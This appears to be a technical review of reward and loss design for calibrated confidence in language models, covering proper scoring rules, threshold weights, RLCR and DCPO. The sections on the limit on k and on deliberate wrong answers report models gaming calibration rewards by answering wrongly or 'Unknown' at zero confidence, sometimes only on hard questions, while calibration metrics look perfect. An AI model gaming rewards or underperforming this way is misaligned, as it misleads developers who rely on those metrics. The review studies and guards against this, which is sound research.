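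| Measure | Real results | Noisy results | Noisy results, extra predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Half the Brier score | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Beta(2,8) weight | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Beta(3,15) weight | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Beta(4,3) weight | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.090 |

The model with the extra predictor discriminates best, but the model fitted to the real results scores clearly better under both clinical weights. It also has a better ordinary Brier score, though the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Zhu and colleagues include Beta(4,3) as an example of an irrational choice. It puts most of its weight on thresholds above 0.5, and the models score almost the same under it.

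The gap is large at low thresholds because the noisy results raise the lowest risk a model predicts. If 15% of results are wrong in each direction, a patient with true risk p has a noisy positive result with probability 0.15 + 0.7p. A model that learns this perfectly never predicts less than 0.15, so at a threshold of 1/8 it recommends a biopsy for every patient. Subtracting 0.15 from each prediction and dividing by 0.7 removes the distortion, and the model with the extra predictor might well then be the best of the three. A weighted Brier score shows which model is better to use without such a correction, but the refitting test is also needed to show which one has more information.

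### Beta curves or intervals

Choosing a Beta curve requires a judgment about its spread as well as its centre. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that practitioners can't easily supply or justify the spread. They add that the curve's peak moves if thresholds are expressed as log-odds instead of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues had already partly answered these objections by pointing out that Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) rank their models identically, so a rough choice is enough.

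Flores and colleagues propose asking only for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, a and b, and weighting everything between them equally. The score is then easy to compute. Confidences below a become a, and those above b become b. The average cost to users in the interval is the Brier score of these clipped confidences, minus the Brier score of perfect confidences clipped in the same way, divided by 2(b−a). (The paper's main theorem omits the 2, which its proof includes.)

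Models of breast cancer risk illustrate this. Guidelines disagree about when to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with recommended risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for three others. When only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have rejected the most useful model for deciding whether to offer tamoxifen.

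Weighting only an interval of confidence levels is a reasonable way to evaluate a model but gives a poor training loss. Flores and colleagues prove that this loss is proper but not strictly proper, because the weight is zero outside the interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0.8 to 0.95, and half of a language model's answers have a 70% chance of being correct and the other half a 30% chance. Reporting 0.5 for every answer gives the same loss as reporting 0.7 and 0.3, but lowers AUROC from 0.70 to 0.50.

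A Beta weight avoids this in theory, but not always in practice. If accepting a wrong answer is seven times as bad as discarding a right one, the threshold is 7/8, and the mirror image of Zhu and colleagues' curve is Beta(8,2). Its weight at 0.1 is about 1/500,000 of its weight at 7/8, so training would hardly ever correct a model that reported 0.1 instead of 0.3. Adding a constant would give every confidence level some weight while still emphasizing those near the threshold.

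### Behavioural calibration

Language model developers have arrived at the same family of losses by asking when a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold t, it answers only when its chance of being correct is above t.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train this directly by drawing a random threshold for each question, putting it in the prompt, and rewarding Qwen3-4B-Instruct accordingly. But on competition mathematics, how often the model declined to answer hardly depended on the threshold. It declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and was still overconfident at t = 1.

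They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state a confidence q. For any threshold t, the training program can work out what the model would have done, answering if q is at least t and abstaining otherwise. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 2t−1 for abstaining. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, this comes to

2zq − q² = z − (q−z)²,

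which is a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier loss. Damani and colleagues had proposed the same combined reward, but here both terms come from one assumption about users. Wu and colleagues also tried thresholds concentrated near 0 and 1, with density proportional to 1/(t(1−t)), which gives a logarithmic reward. In general, a density u(t) gives the threshold weight w(c) = 2u(c).

They measured success by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers when the model chose to answer. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, abstaining raised the logarithm of the small model's ratio by an average of 0.806 across thresholds, compared with 0.207 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model that has since been superseded. These figures measure how much each model gains from abstaining, so they don't mean that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5. The training also carried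 over to short factual questions. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers.

The result of averaging over evenly spread thresholds depends on how the rewards are scaled. Wu and colleagues rescaled them to stay between −1 and 1. In the original rule, the value of a correct answer is fixed and only the deduction for an error grows with t. Averaging that rule evenly gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1−q) for an incorrect one. The corresponding weight is 1/(1−c), ten times as large at 0.9 as at 0. Flores and colleagues find the same factor in medicine when they average net benefit, a common measure that also fixes the value of a correct positive decision. A developer has to decide how heavily to penalize an error at each threshold, as well as how common each threshold is.

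### A spectrum of weights

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* arranges rewards of this kind on a spectrum from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. All of them include a reward for being correct, and none gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, as some other combined rewards do. The scheme called Overconfidence-k gives a correct answer

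[(k+1)·ln(1+kq) − kq] / N, where N = (k+1)·ln(k+1) − k,

and an incorrect one [ln(1+kq) − kq] / N. The reward for a correct answer rises with q at the rate

k²(1−q) / [N(1+kq)].

In the threshold representation this rate equals (1−q)w(q), so the weight is

w(c) = k² / [N(1+kc)].

The reward for an incorrect answer falls at the rate q·w(q) with the same w, which confirms that the scheme is proper. The weight is proportional to 1/(1+kc), so it is largest at low thresholds. Underconfidence-k reverses the direction. By the same steps, its weight is

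w(c) = k² / [(k − ln(1+k))·(1+k(1−c))],

which is proportional to 1/(1+k(1−c)) and largest at high thresholds.

As k approaches zero, both schemes approach Brier-1, the ordinary Brier loss with a reward of 1 for correct answers. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches a reward for correctness alone, and Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid, the reward with weight 1/(1−c). The table shows the weights at three thresholds and how much misreporting lowers the expected reward when p is 0.5.

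| Scheme | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Cost of reporting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1.67 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 2.82 | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Brier-1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1.45 | 2.23 | 4.78 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The asymmetry holds at every p. Overstating by d adds the integral of u·w(p+u) from u = 0 to d to the expected loss, and understating by d adds the same integral with w(p−u) in place of w(p+u). Overstating therefore adds more loss than understating by the same amount if w rises with c, and less if w falls.

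### Why imperfect training leaves a bias

All these schemes have their optimum at q = p, so a perfectly trained model would be unbiased under any of them. Real models miss the optimum, and the weighting influences the direction of their error.

One cause is variation in the number the model writes. Suppose p is 0.5 and the model's reports unavoidably fall 0.2 above or 0.2 below their average, equally often. With w(c) = c, the average excess loss is 0.0100 if the reports are 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.0082 if they are 0.2 and 0.6. No other average gives a lower loss, so the best average report is 0.4, even though the loss is strictly proper. Under the Brier loss, the best average is still 0.5 because the variation adds the same amount of loss wherever the average is.

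Stopping training too early is another cause. Models usually start out overconfident, and the weight at high thresholds determines how strongly the reward pushes their confidence down. If p is 0.5 and the model reports 0.9, it loses 0.018 under Overconfidence-1000, 0.16 under Brier-1 and 0.40 under the Brier-log hybrid. In reinforcement learning, rewards also vary because some answers are right and others wrong, so a difference of 0.018 is hard to detect amid that variation.

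### Training along the spectrum

The paper tested the whole spectrum on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA supplies ten source texts per question, two of them relevant, and a modified version removes two texts at random, so the model must sometimes rely on memory. The paper ran fewer tests on two other models, using DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA for Qwen3-4B and only the modified HotpotQA for Gemma 4 E2B.

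The models wrote their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The training program added 0.5 and divided by 101 to get q, so q was never exactly 0 or 1, where some of the rewards are infinite. Training used eight responses per question and variants of GRPO that don't divide rewards by their standard deviation, because that division can itself cause overconfidence. Runs lasted 500 steps for the Qwen2.5 model and between 60 and 200 for the others.

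The main outcome was calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence, so negative values mean overconfidence. Overconfidence generally decreased across the spectrum for all three models. On BigMath, the Qwen2.5 model was most overconfident after training for correctness alone, slightly less overconfident with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with either Brier-1 or the Brier-log hybrid. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where it often failed to produce a valid response format.

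The direction of the trend agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the asymmetry. The schemes are scaled so that a correct answer at full confidence always scores 1, which leaves Overconfidence-1000 with small penalties for both overstating and understating confidence. At p = 0.5, its penalty is less than a quarter of Brier-1's, even for understating. Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from these small penalties instead of from the asymmetry. Training for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, even though it has no asymmetry because its weight is zero everywhere. A cleaner test would match the average penalties and change only the slope of w.

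Calibration bias can be zero even when calibration is poor, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. A large bias does imply poor calibration, since ECE can't be smaller than the size of the bias. Calibration bias also doesn't measure discrimination.

Stronger weights at high thresholds may reduce accuracy. On the easiest third of DeepMath-103K, the Qwen2.5 model got 53.1% of problems right after training for correctness alone, 51.1% with Brier-1, 49.5% with Underconfidence-4 and 33.1% with the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid also did much worse on the harder problems in that set, but on the other three sets it stayed within three percentage points of correctness-only training.

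The weight suggests two possible reasons. First, in these schemes, the reward for a correct answer at confidence q exceeds the reward for an incorrect one by the total weight below q. At q = 0.3 this difference is 0.60 for Brier-1 and 0.36 for the hybrid, so an unsure model gains less from getting the answer right under the hybrid. Second, the hybrid's penalty for a mistake at the highest possible confidence is 4.3, compared with 0.99 for Brier-1. Early in training, when the model is overconfident, such penalties could outweigh the signal about how to solve the problems. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either would matter most on problems the model finds hard.

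### Weighting the gradient

A developer can apply a threshold weight without working out the integrals by multiplying the Brier loss's derivative with respect to q, 2(q−z), by a positive function v(q). The result is the derivative of the loss with threshold weight w(c) = 2v(c), and its expected value, 2(q−p)·v(q), is still zero only at q = p. If the training program multiplies the loss by v(q) instead, it must treat v(q) as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise, the derivative gains an extra term that can move the minimum of the expected loss away from q = p.

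With respect to the log-odds of q, the logarithmic loss has derivative q−z and the Brier loss has derivative 2q(1−q)·(q−z). The gradient of the Brier loss is therefore the gradient of the logarithmic loss weighted by 2q(1−q), which is largest at q = 1/2, where the model is least certain.

The function v must not depend on whether the answer was correct. Focal loss, a popular variant of the logarithmic loss, violates this condition. It multiplies the loss by (1−q)^γ for a correct answer and by q^γ for an incorrect one, to reduce the influence of examples the model already gets right. With γ = 2 and p = 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at q = 0.63.

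Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*, argue that focal loss helps calibration by giving more weight to uncertain examples, and that the weight should go on the gradient. They use the Brier score of each prediction as the measure of uncertainty. But the Brier score depends on the outcome. Applied to a model's confidence in its answers, the method multiplies the derivative q−z by a multiple of (q−z)², and the expected result is zero when

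q/(1−q) = [p/(1−p)]^(1/3).

At p = 0.8 the best confidence to report is 0.61, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.73. This weight pulls confidences towards 0.5, whereas a label weight shifts them all in one direction.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless report better calibration for image classifiers, probably because the weight, like the label weight in CURE, lowers confidence that starts out too high. The distortion at the optimum divides the log-odds by three, so temperature scaling with a multiplier of 3 removes it and restores p. The distortion doesn't change the order of any two answers, so AUROC is unaffected.

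A small change would make the method proper. The program could replace the actual Brier score with the score expected under the model's own confidence q, which is q(1−q)² + (1−q)q² = q(1−q). This is also large for uncertain answers and small for confident ones, but it depends only on q. Weighting the logarithmic loss this way gives half the gradient of the ordinary Brier loss.

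## Weighting the Brier term against the reward for correct answers

Label weights and threshold weights change the confidence loss itself. When reinforcement learning trains the answers as well as the confidence, a developer must also decide how much the confidence loss counts against the reward for being right. The simplest combined reward is

z − k(q−z)²,

where k is the Brier coefficient. For any given answer, the best confidence to report is p, whatever the value of k. But the model also chooses the answer. If k is too large, it can earn more by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

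### RLCR

Damani and colleagues introduced this reward with k = 1 and named the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.96 and an incorrect one receives −0.64. Training applies the reward to the whole response, so it shapes the reasoning, answer, analysis and stated confidence.

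The expected reward is provably highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports its true confidence in that answer. In theory, then, a model that maximizes this reward is calibrated without losing accuracy.

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with 32 responses per question. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA. A third kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept one, and a third kept neither, so the model often had to guess. The HotpotQA test questions all had both paragraphs.

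Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with the correct-only model described earlier and with three separate confidence estimators trained on that model's answers. Two were language models of the same size, fine-tuned as classifiers, one with the logarithmic loss and one with the Brier loss. The third was a linear probe. The right half of the table gives averages over six question sets outside the training data.

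| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correct-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + classifier, logarithmic loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| + classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| + linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
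| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct-only reward, and their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. The classifiers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but they need a second large model, and their ranking of answers deteriorated more on unfamiliar questions.

RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is still high, and it varied widely between them. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model got only 12% of the SimpleQA questions right. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right, the correct-only model looked well calibrated only because it was always confident.

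The results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, RLCR and the correct-only reward had almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%), and RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But both classifiers also reached 0.10, and they discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched that AUROC only after preliminary supervised training on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

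That preparation lowered accuracy on question sets outside mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent loss of ability was a formatting problem.

Damani and colleagues also checked how much of the gain on HotpotQA came from the written analysis. Without it, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 instead of 0.03, and its responses were less than half as long. The correct-only model had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted for the same analysis. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

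Two other models showed the same pattern on HotpotQA. Compared with correct-only training, RLCR kept accuracy within one point and reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### The limit on k

If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is

V(p) = p − k·p(1−p).

The second term is the part of the Brier loss that no report can remove. It is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, so a model can escape it by being certainly right or by being certainly wrong. The slope of V is

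1 − k + 2kp,

which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. V therefore rises with p everywhere only if k is at most 1. The table gives V for four coefficients.

| k | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.656 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.080 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.260 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | 1 |

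At k = 2, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0, which is higher. In general, when k is above 1, the deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt if p is below 1 − 1/k.

Damani and colleagues derive the limit for any proper loss S(q,z), with a reward of λ for a correct answer. The slope of the honest expected reward is then λ − S(p,1) + S(p,0), the difference between the rewards for a correct and an incorrect answer at confidence p. A small rise in p makes the first reward more likely and the second less likely. The report changes too, but this has no first-order effect because the honest report was already the best one. The condition for never rewarding failure is therefore

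S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier loss, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic loss, the left side is log((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no λ is large enough.

Some developers write the reward as a weighted average,

a·z − (1−a)(q−z)².

Dividing by a gives the earlier form with k = (1−a)/a, so k ≤ 1 means a ≥ 0.5. RLCR corresponds to a = 0.5, the lowest safe value. Giving the Brier term two thirds of the weight corresponds to k = 2, which is over the limit. *The Confidence Dichotomy* multiplies the Brier term by one third, which corresponds to a = 0.75, well inside the limit.

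### Why the usual measures miss it

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its best answer has an 80% chance of being correct on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half. The model can attempt them all honestly, or it can deliberately answer the harder half wrong and report 0% confidence in those answers.

| Measure | Attempts everything | Gives up on the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 40% |
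| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.753 | 0.917 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.080 |
| Average reward, k = 1 | 0.365 | 0.320 |
| Average reward, k = 2 | 0.180 | 0.240 |

A model that gives up on a question gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, with its lowest confidence. This leaves calibration perfect and improves both AUROC and the Brier score, so the problem is visible only in the model's accuracy.

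Weighting the Brier term against the reward for correct answers involves a trade-off between accuracy and confidence quality. This differs from a trade-off between calibration and discrimination, where the answers can stay the same while their confidence changes. The refitting test can show whether a calibration error is removable, but relabelling confidence can't recover a correct answer that the model didn't give.

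### Experiments on deliberate wrong answers

As k grows very large, training approaches using the Brier score alone. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of −p(1−p), so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than any uncertain answer. Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, starting with a model that had already become accurate through training that rewarded only correctness. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which reduced its accuracy to zero but made its Brier score and ECE perfect.

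*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking and tests for it in the same experiments as its spectrum of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first three columns cover only the hardest group of questions in each set, which for the modified HotpotQA is the questions with both relevant texts removed.

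| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath-103K, hard | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic, k = 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Logarithmic, k = 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

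At k = 2, the model stopped solving any DeepMath-103K problems, even the easy ones. On the modified HotpotQA, it gave up more often on harder questions. Accuracy fell by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, relative to correct-only training. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did no visible harm on BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA.

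The break-even point of 50% applies to the probability that a particular answer is correct, not to a group's average accuracy. The BigMath result is therefore consistent with it, even though the model solved just 32% of the hard problems after correct-only training. If the model is nearly sure to solve a third of the problems and nearly sure to fail the rest, it gains almost nothing by giving up.

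The model must also be able to recognize the questions on which giving up earns more reward. If it can't, it has to treat all questions alike, and whether answering or giving up earns more depends on its overall accuracy. Averaged over the difficulty groups, correct-only accuracy was about 68% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, but 45% on DeepMath-103K and 42% on the modified HotpotQA. Setting k = 2 caused hacking only on the two datasets below 50%.

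The logarithmic reward with k = 1 fits this explanation too. Its break-even point is about 65%, just below the averages for BigMath and HotpotQA, where it lowered accuracy by one to six points. Four data sets are too few to establish a rule, but overall accuracy looks like a useful warning sign.

An ability to recognize likely failures would also explain why the model gave up selectively on one dataset and completely on another. In the modified HotpotQA, it can detect when the texts don't contain the answer. The difficulty groups in DeepMath-103K were more alike, with accuracies of 53%, 39% and 42%. Even in the group with the highest accuracy, attempts with a stated confidence of 53% would receive an average reward of only 0.03 at k = 2, so training gave the model little incentive to keep trying.

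Selective hacking is easy to overlook if overall accuracy is still rising during training. A developer can check for it by comparing accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a run that rewards only correctness.

### Why one logarithmic reward survived

In these experiments, the lowest confidence a model could report was 1/202, which bounds the logarithmic penalty. The version with k = 1 collapsed despite this bound. At the lowest confidence, that version's reward is 4.3 lower for a correct answer than for an incorrect one.

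The surviving version also had a smaller coefficient, 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. With clipping and this coefficient, a correct answer at the lowest confidence earns 0.001 more than an incorrect one, so the logarithmic reward favours correct answers at every confidence the model can report.

Damani and colleagues had earlier reported mixed results for the logarithmic reward with a coefficient of 1. In their artificial task, the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The model could also decline by answering "−1" with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic reward, it declined nearly every time. With the Brier reward at k = 1, it kept predicting and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02.

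On HotpotQA, however, the same logarithmic reward gave an accuracy of 59.5%, only slightly below RLCR's 62.1%. This rules out a general collapse, but the test questions included all the relevant paragraphs, so the result is little evidence of whether the model had learned to give up when paragraphs were missing. In later experiments with a smaller model, the logarithmic reward cut accuracy to 20.2% even on questions with both relevant texts. Damani and colleagues suggest that hacking depends on both the data and the size of the model.

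### The cost of a safe coefficient

A coefficient of k = 1 is safe, but it changes how much reward the model gains from improving its accuracy. Under a correct-only reward, raising the probability of a correct answer, p, by 0.01 always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. At k = 1, a model that honestly reports p as its confidence has an expected reward of p², with a slope of 2p. The same increase therefore adds about 0.001 at p = 0.05 and about 0.018 at p = 0.9. Hard questions, which have the most room for improvement, contribute the least to training. At k = 0.5 the slope is 0.5 + p, so an improvement on even the hardest questions adds at least half as much as it would under the correct-only reward.

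A smaller coefficient weakens the training signal for confidence, because it proportionally shrinks the penalty for misreporting. Values of k within the limit are safe, but the limit doesn't determine which of them is best.

In the experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training with k = 1 gave slightly lower accuracy than correct-only training in nine of the ten groups of questions, by at most 2.2 percentage points.

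Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger drop in accuracy with Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, where both models got about 90% right, RLCR was only 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO. On the much harder AIME 2024, RLCR got 32.8% right and GRPO got 42.5%. On programming problems, the gap was 1.3 points on the easy HumanEval+ and 5.3 points on a version of the harder LiveCodeBench. A slope of 2p would produce this pattern of larger gaps on harder problems, although AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its results are noisy.

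Some of the gap may instead come from the prompt. The correct-only model scored 42.5% on AIME 2024 without being asked for a confidence, and 40.0% when it had to write one. Averaged over five mathematics sets, the request lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, close to RLCR's 56.5%. An unfamiliar prompt may hurt the accuracy of a model trained only to answer, so neither comparison with RLCR is entirely fair.

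### Separating the two goals

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between gradients. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a question and uses each half the time. The first is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9, and the second is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.5. Average confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 50%, so the model is overconfident by 0.2. If it uses the second way 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 48%, but calibration improves because average confidence falls further, to 0.66, which narrows the gap to 0.18.

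They prove that this conflict arises whenever a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often correct. The proof treats confidence as a fixed property of each response, but a model that writes its confidence after the answer can do better by keeping the answer and writing a lower number. The conflict therefore affects the course of training, but it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem that the best model is both accurate and calibrated.

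Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), uses a special token to divide each response into an answer part and a confidence part. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of the answer tokens, and the reward for confidence adjusts only those of the confidence tokens. Because the confidence reward never reinforces the answer, the model no longer gains anything by giving a deliberately wrong one. DCPO also scales the two rewards separately, so it needs neither k nor a limit on it. The two parts still share the model's parameters, so training one can affect the other indirectly.

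| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Programming: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-only GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 51.4% | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |

These are averages over five mathematics sets and three programming sets. On mathematics, the correct-only model's confidence is the probability of its whole response. DCPO kept the accuracy of correct-only training and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy on mathematics fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

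DCPO also differs from RLCR in its confidence reward, which is −|q − t|. The target t combines whether the attempt was correct with the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were correct, much like CREDO's target. Ma and colleagues prove that separated training gives calibrated confidence under a strictly proper score, but −|q − t| is not strictly proper.

Suppose 40% of the attempts at a question are correct and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.7 for a correct attempt and 0.2 for an incorrect one. The best report is 0.7 when p is above one half and 0.2 when it is below, so an answer with a 55% chance of being correct gets the same confidence as one with a 95% chance.

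The low ECE must therefore come from something other than the optimum of this reward. The share of correct attempts probably helps by making the target less noisy, but it can't replace the individual outcomes. Removing the individual outcomes raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209. Removing the shares raised ECE only to 0.138 but lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%.

Damani and colleagues had tested separation with a true Brier reward, and it worked less well. They took a model trained on correctness alone and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, so separation did prevent deliberate failure. But ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the already trained model was a poor starting point, perhaps because its responses had become too uniform, and that learning both skills together may help each. DCPO trains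 both parts at the same time, which may explain why separation worked better there. A direct test would use the Brier reward in DCPO and change nothing else.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

All these methods score the confidence that the model writes as a number. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Amazon) instead examines internal confidence, the probability of the token that states the model's decision. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 500 examples in each training set.

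One version of each model was trained by supervised learning on the correct decision, using the logarithmic loss. The other was trained by GRPO with a reward only for correct decisions. The table averages the published results over the three models and four test sets, two of which come from outside the training data.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised | 83.2% | 0.063 |
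| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |

GRPO produced more accurate models than supervised training, but they were less well calibrated. GRPO improved calibration over the untrained models mostly by raising accuracy. Confidence after GRPO was still bunched near 1, and a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. GRPO's ECE was 0.133, close to its error rate of 14.0%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the supervised models decided without reasoning. Reasoning tends to raise both accuracy and the probability of the final answer. To learn why GRPO stayed overconfident, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, depending on the model and the task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, because the reasoning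 before it had already reached the decision.

This limits what any reward can do for this kind of confidence, because reinforcement learning works by comparing responses. If every response has a confidence near 1, none is better calibrated for training to reinforce, so adding a Brier term to the reward would have little effect, whatever its coefficient. Yaldiz and colleagues instead adjust the probability of the decision token directly during reinforcement learning. This kept accuracy at the level of ordinary GRPO and lowered ECE by up to 0.09.

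## Why calibration error can fall while discrimination stalls

In the models that Yaldiz and colleagues studied, internal confidence was so close to 1 in every response that reinforcement learning had no better confidence values to reinforce. Verbalised confidence has a similar problem. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but training on it often improves only calibration.

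Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being correct and the other half have a 30% chance. The model starts by writing "0.9" after every answer.

| Behavior | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 0.9 every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Writes 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Writes 0.9 or 0.3, whichever is right | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Changing the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 on every answer removes all the calibration error and half the avoidable Brier loss. Relabelling the confidence values after training could achieve the same thing. To remove the other half of the avoidable loss, the model has to learn which answers are doubtful.

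### Confidence on a few values

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence scores that models write before any confidence training. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo3-7B on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the scores for incorrect answers clustered at the same high values as those for correct ones.

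Larger models do this too. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a revised version of *Rescaling confidence*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" after 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were correct. The format explains part of this, since every model discriminated slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20, by a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

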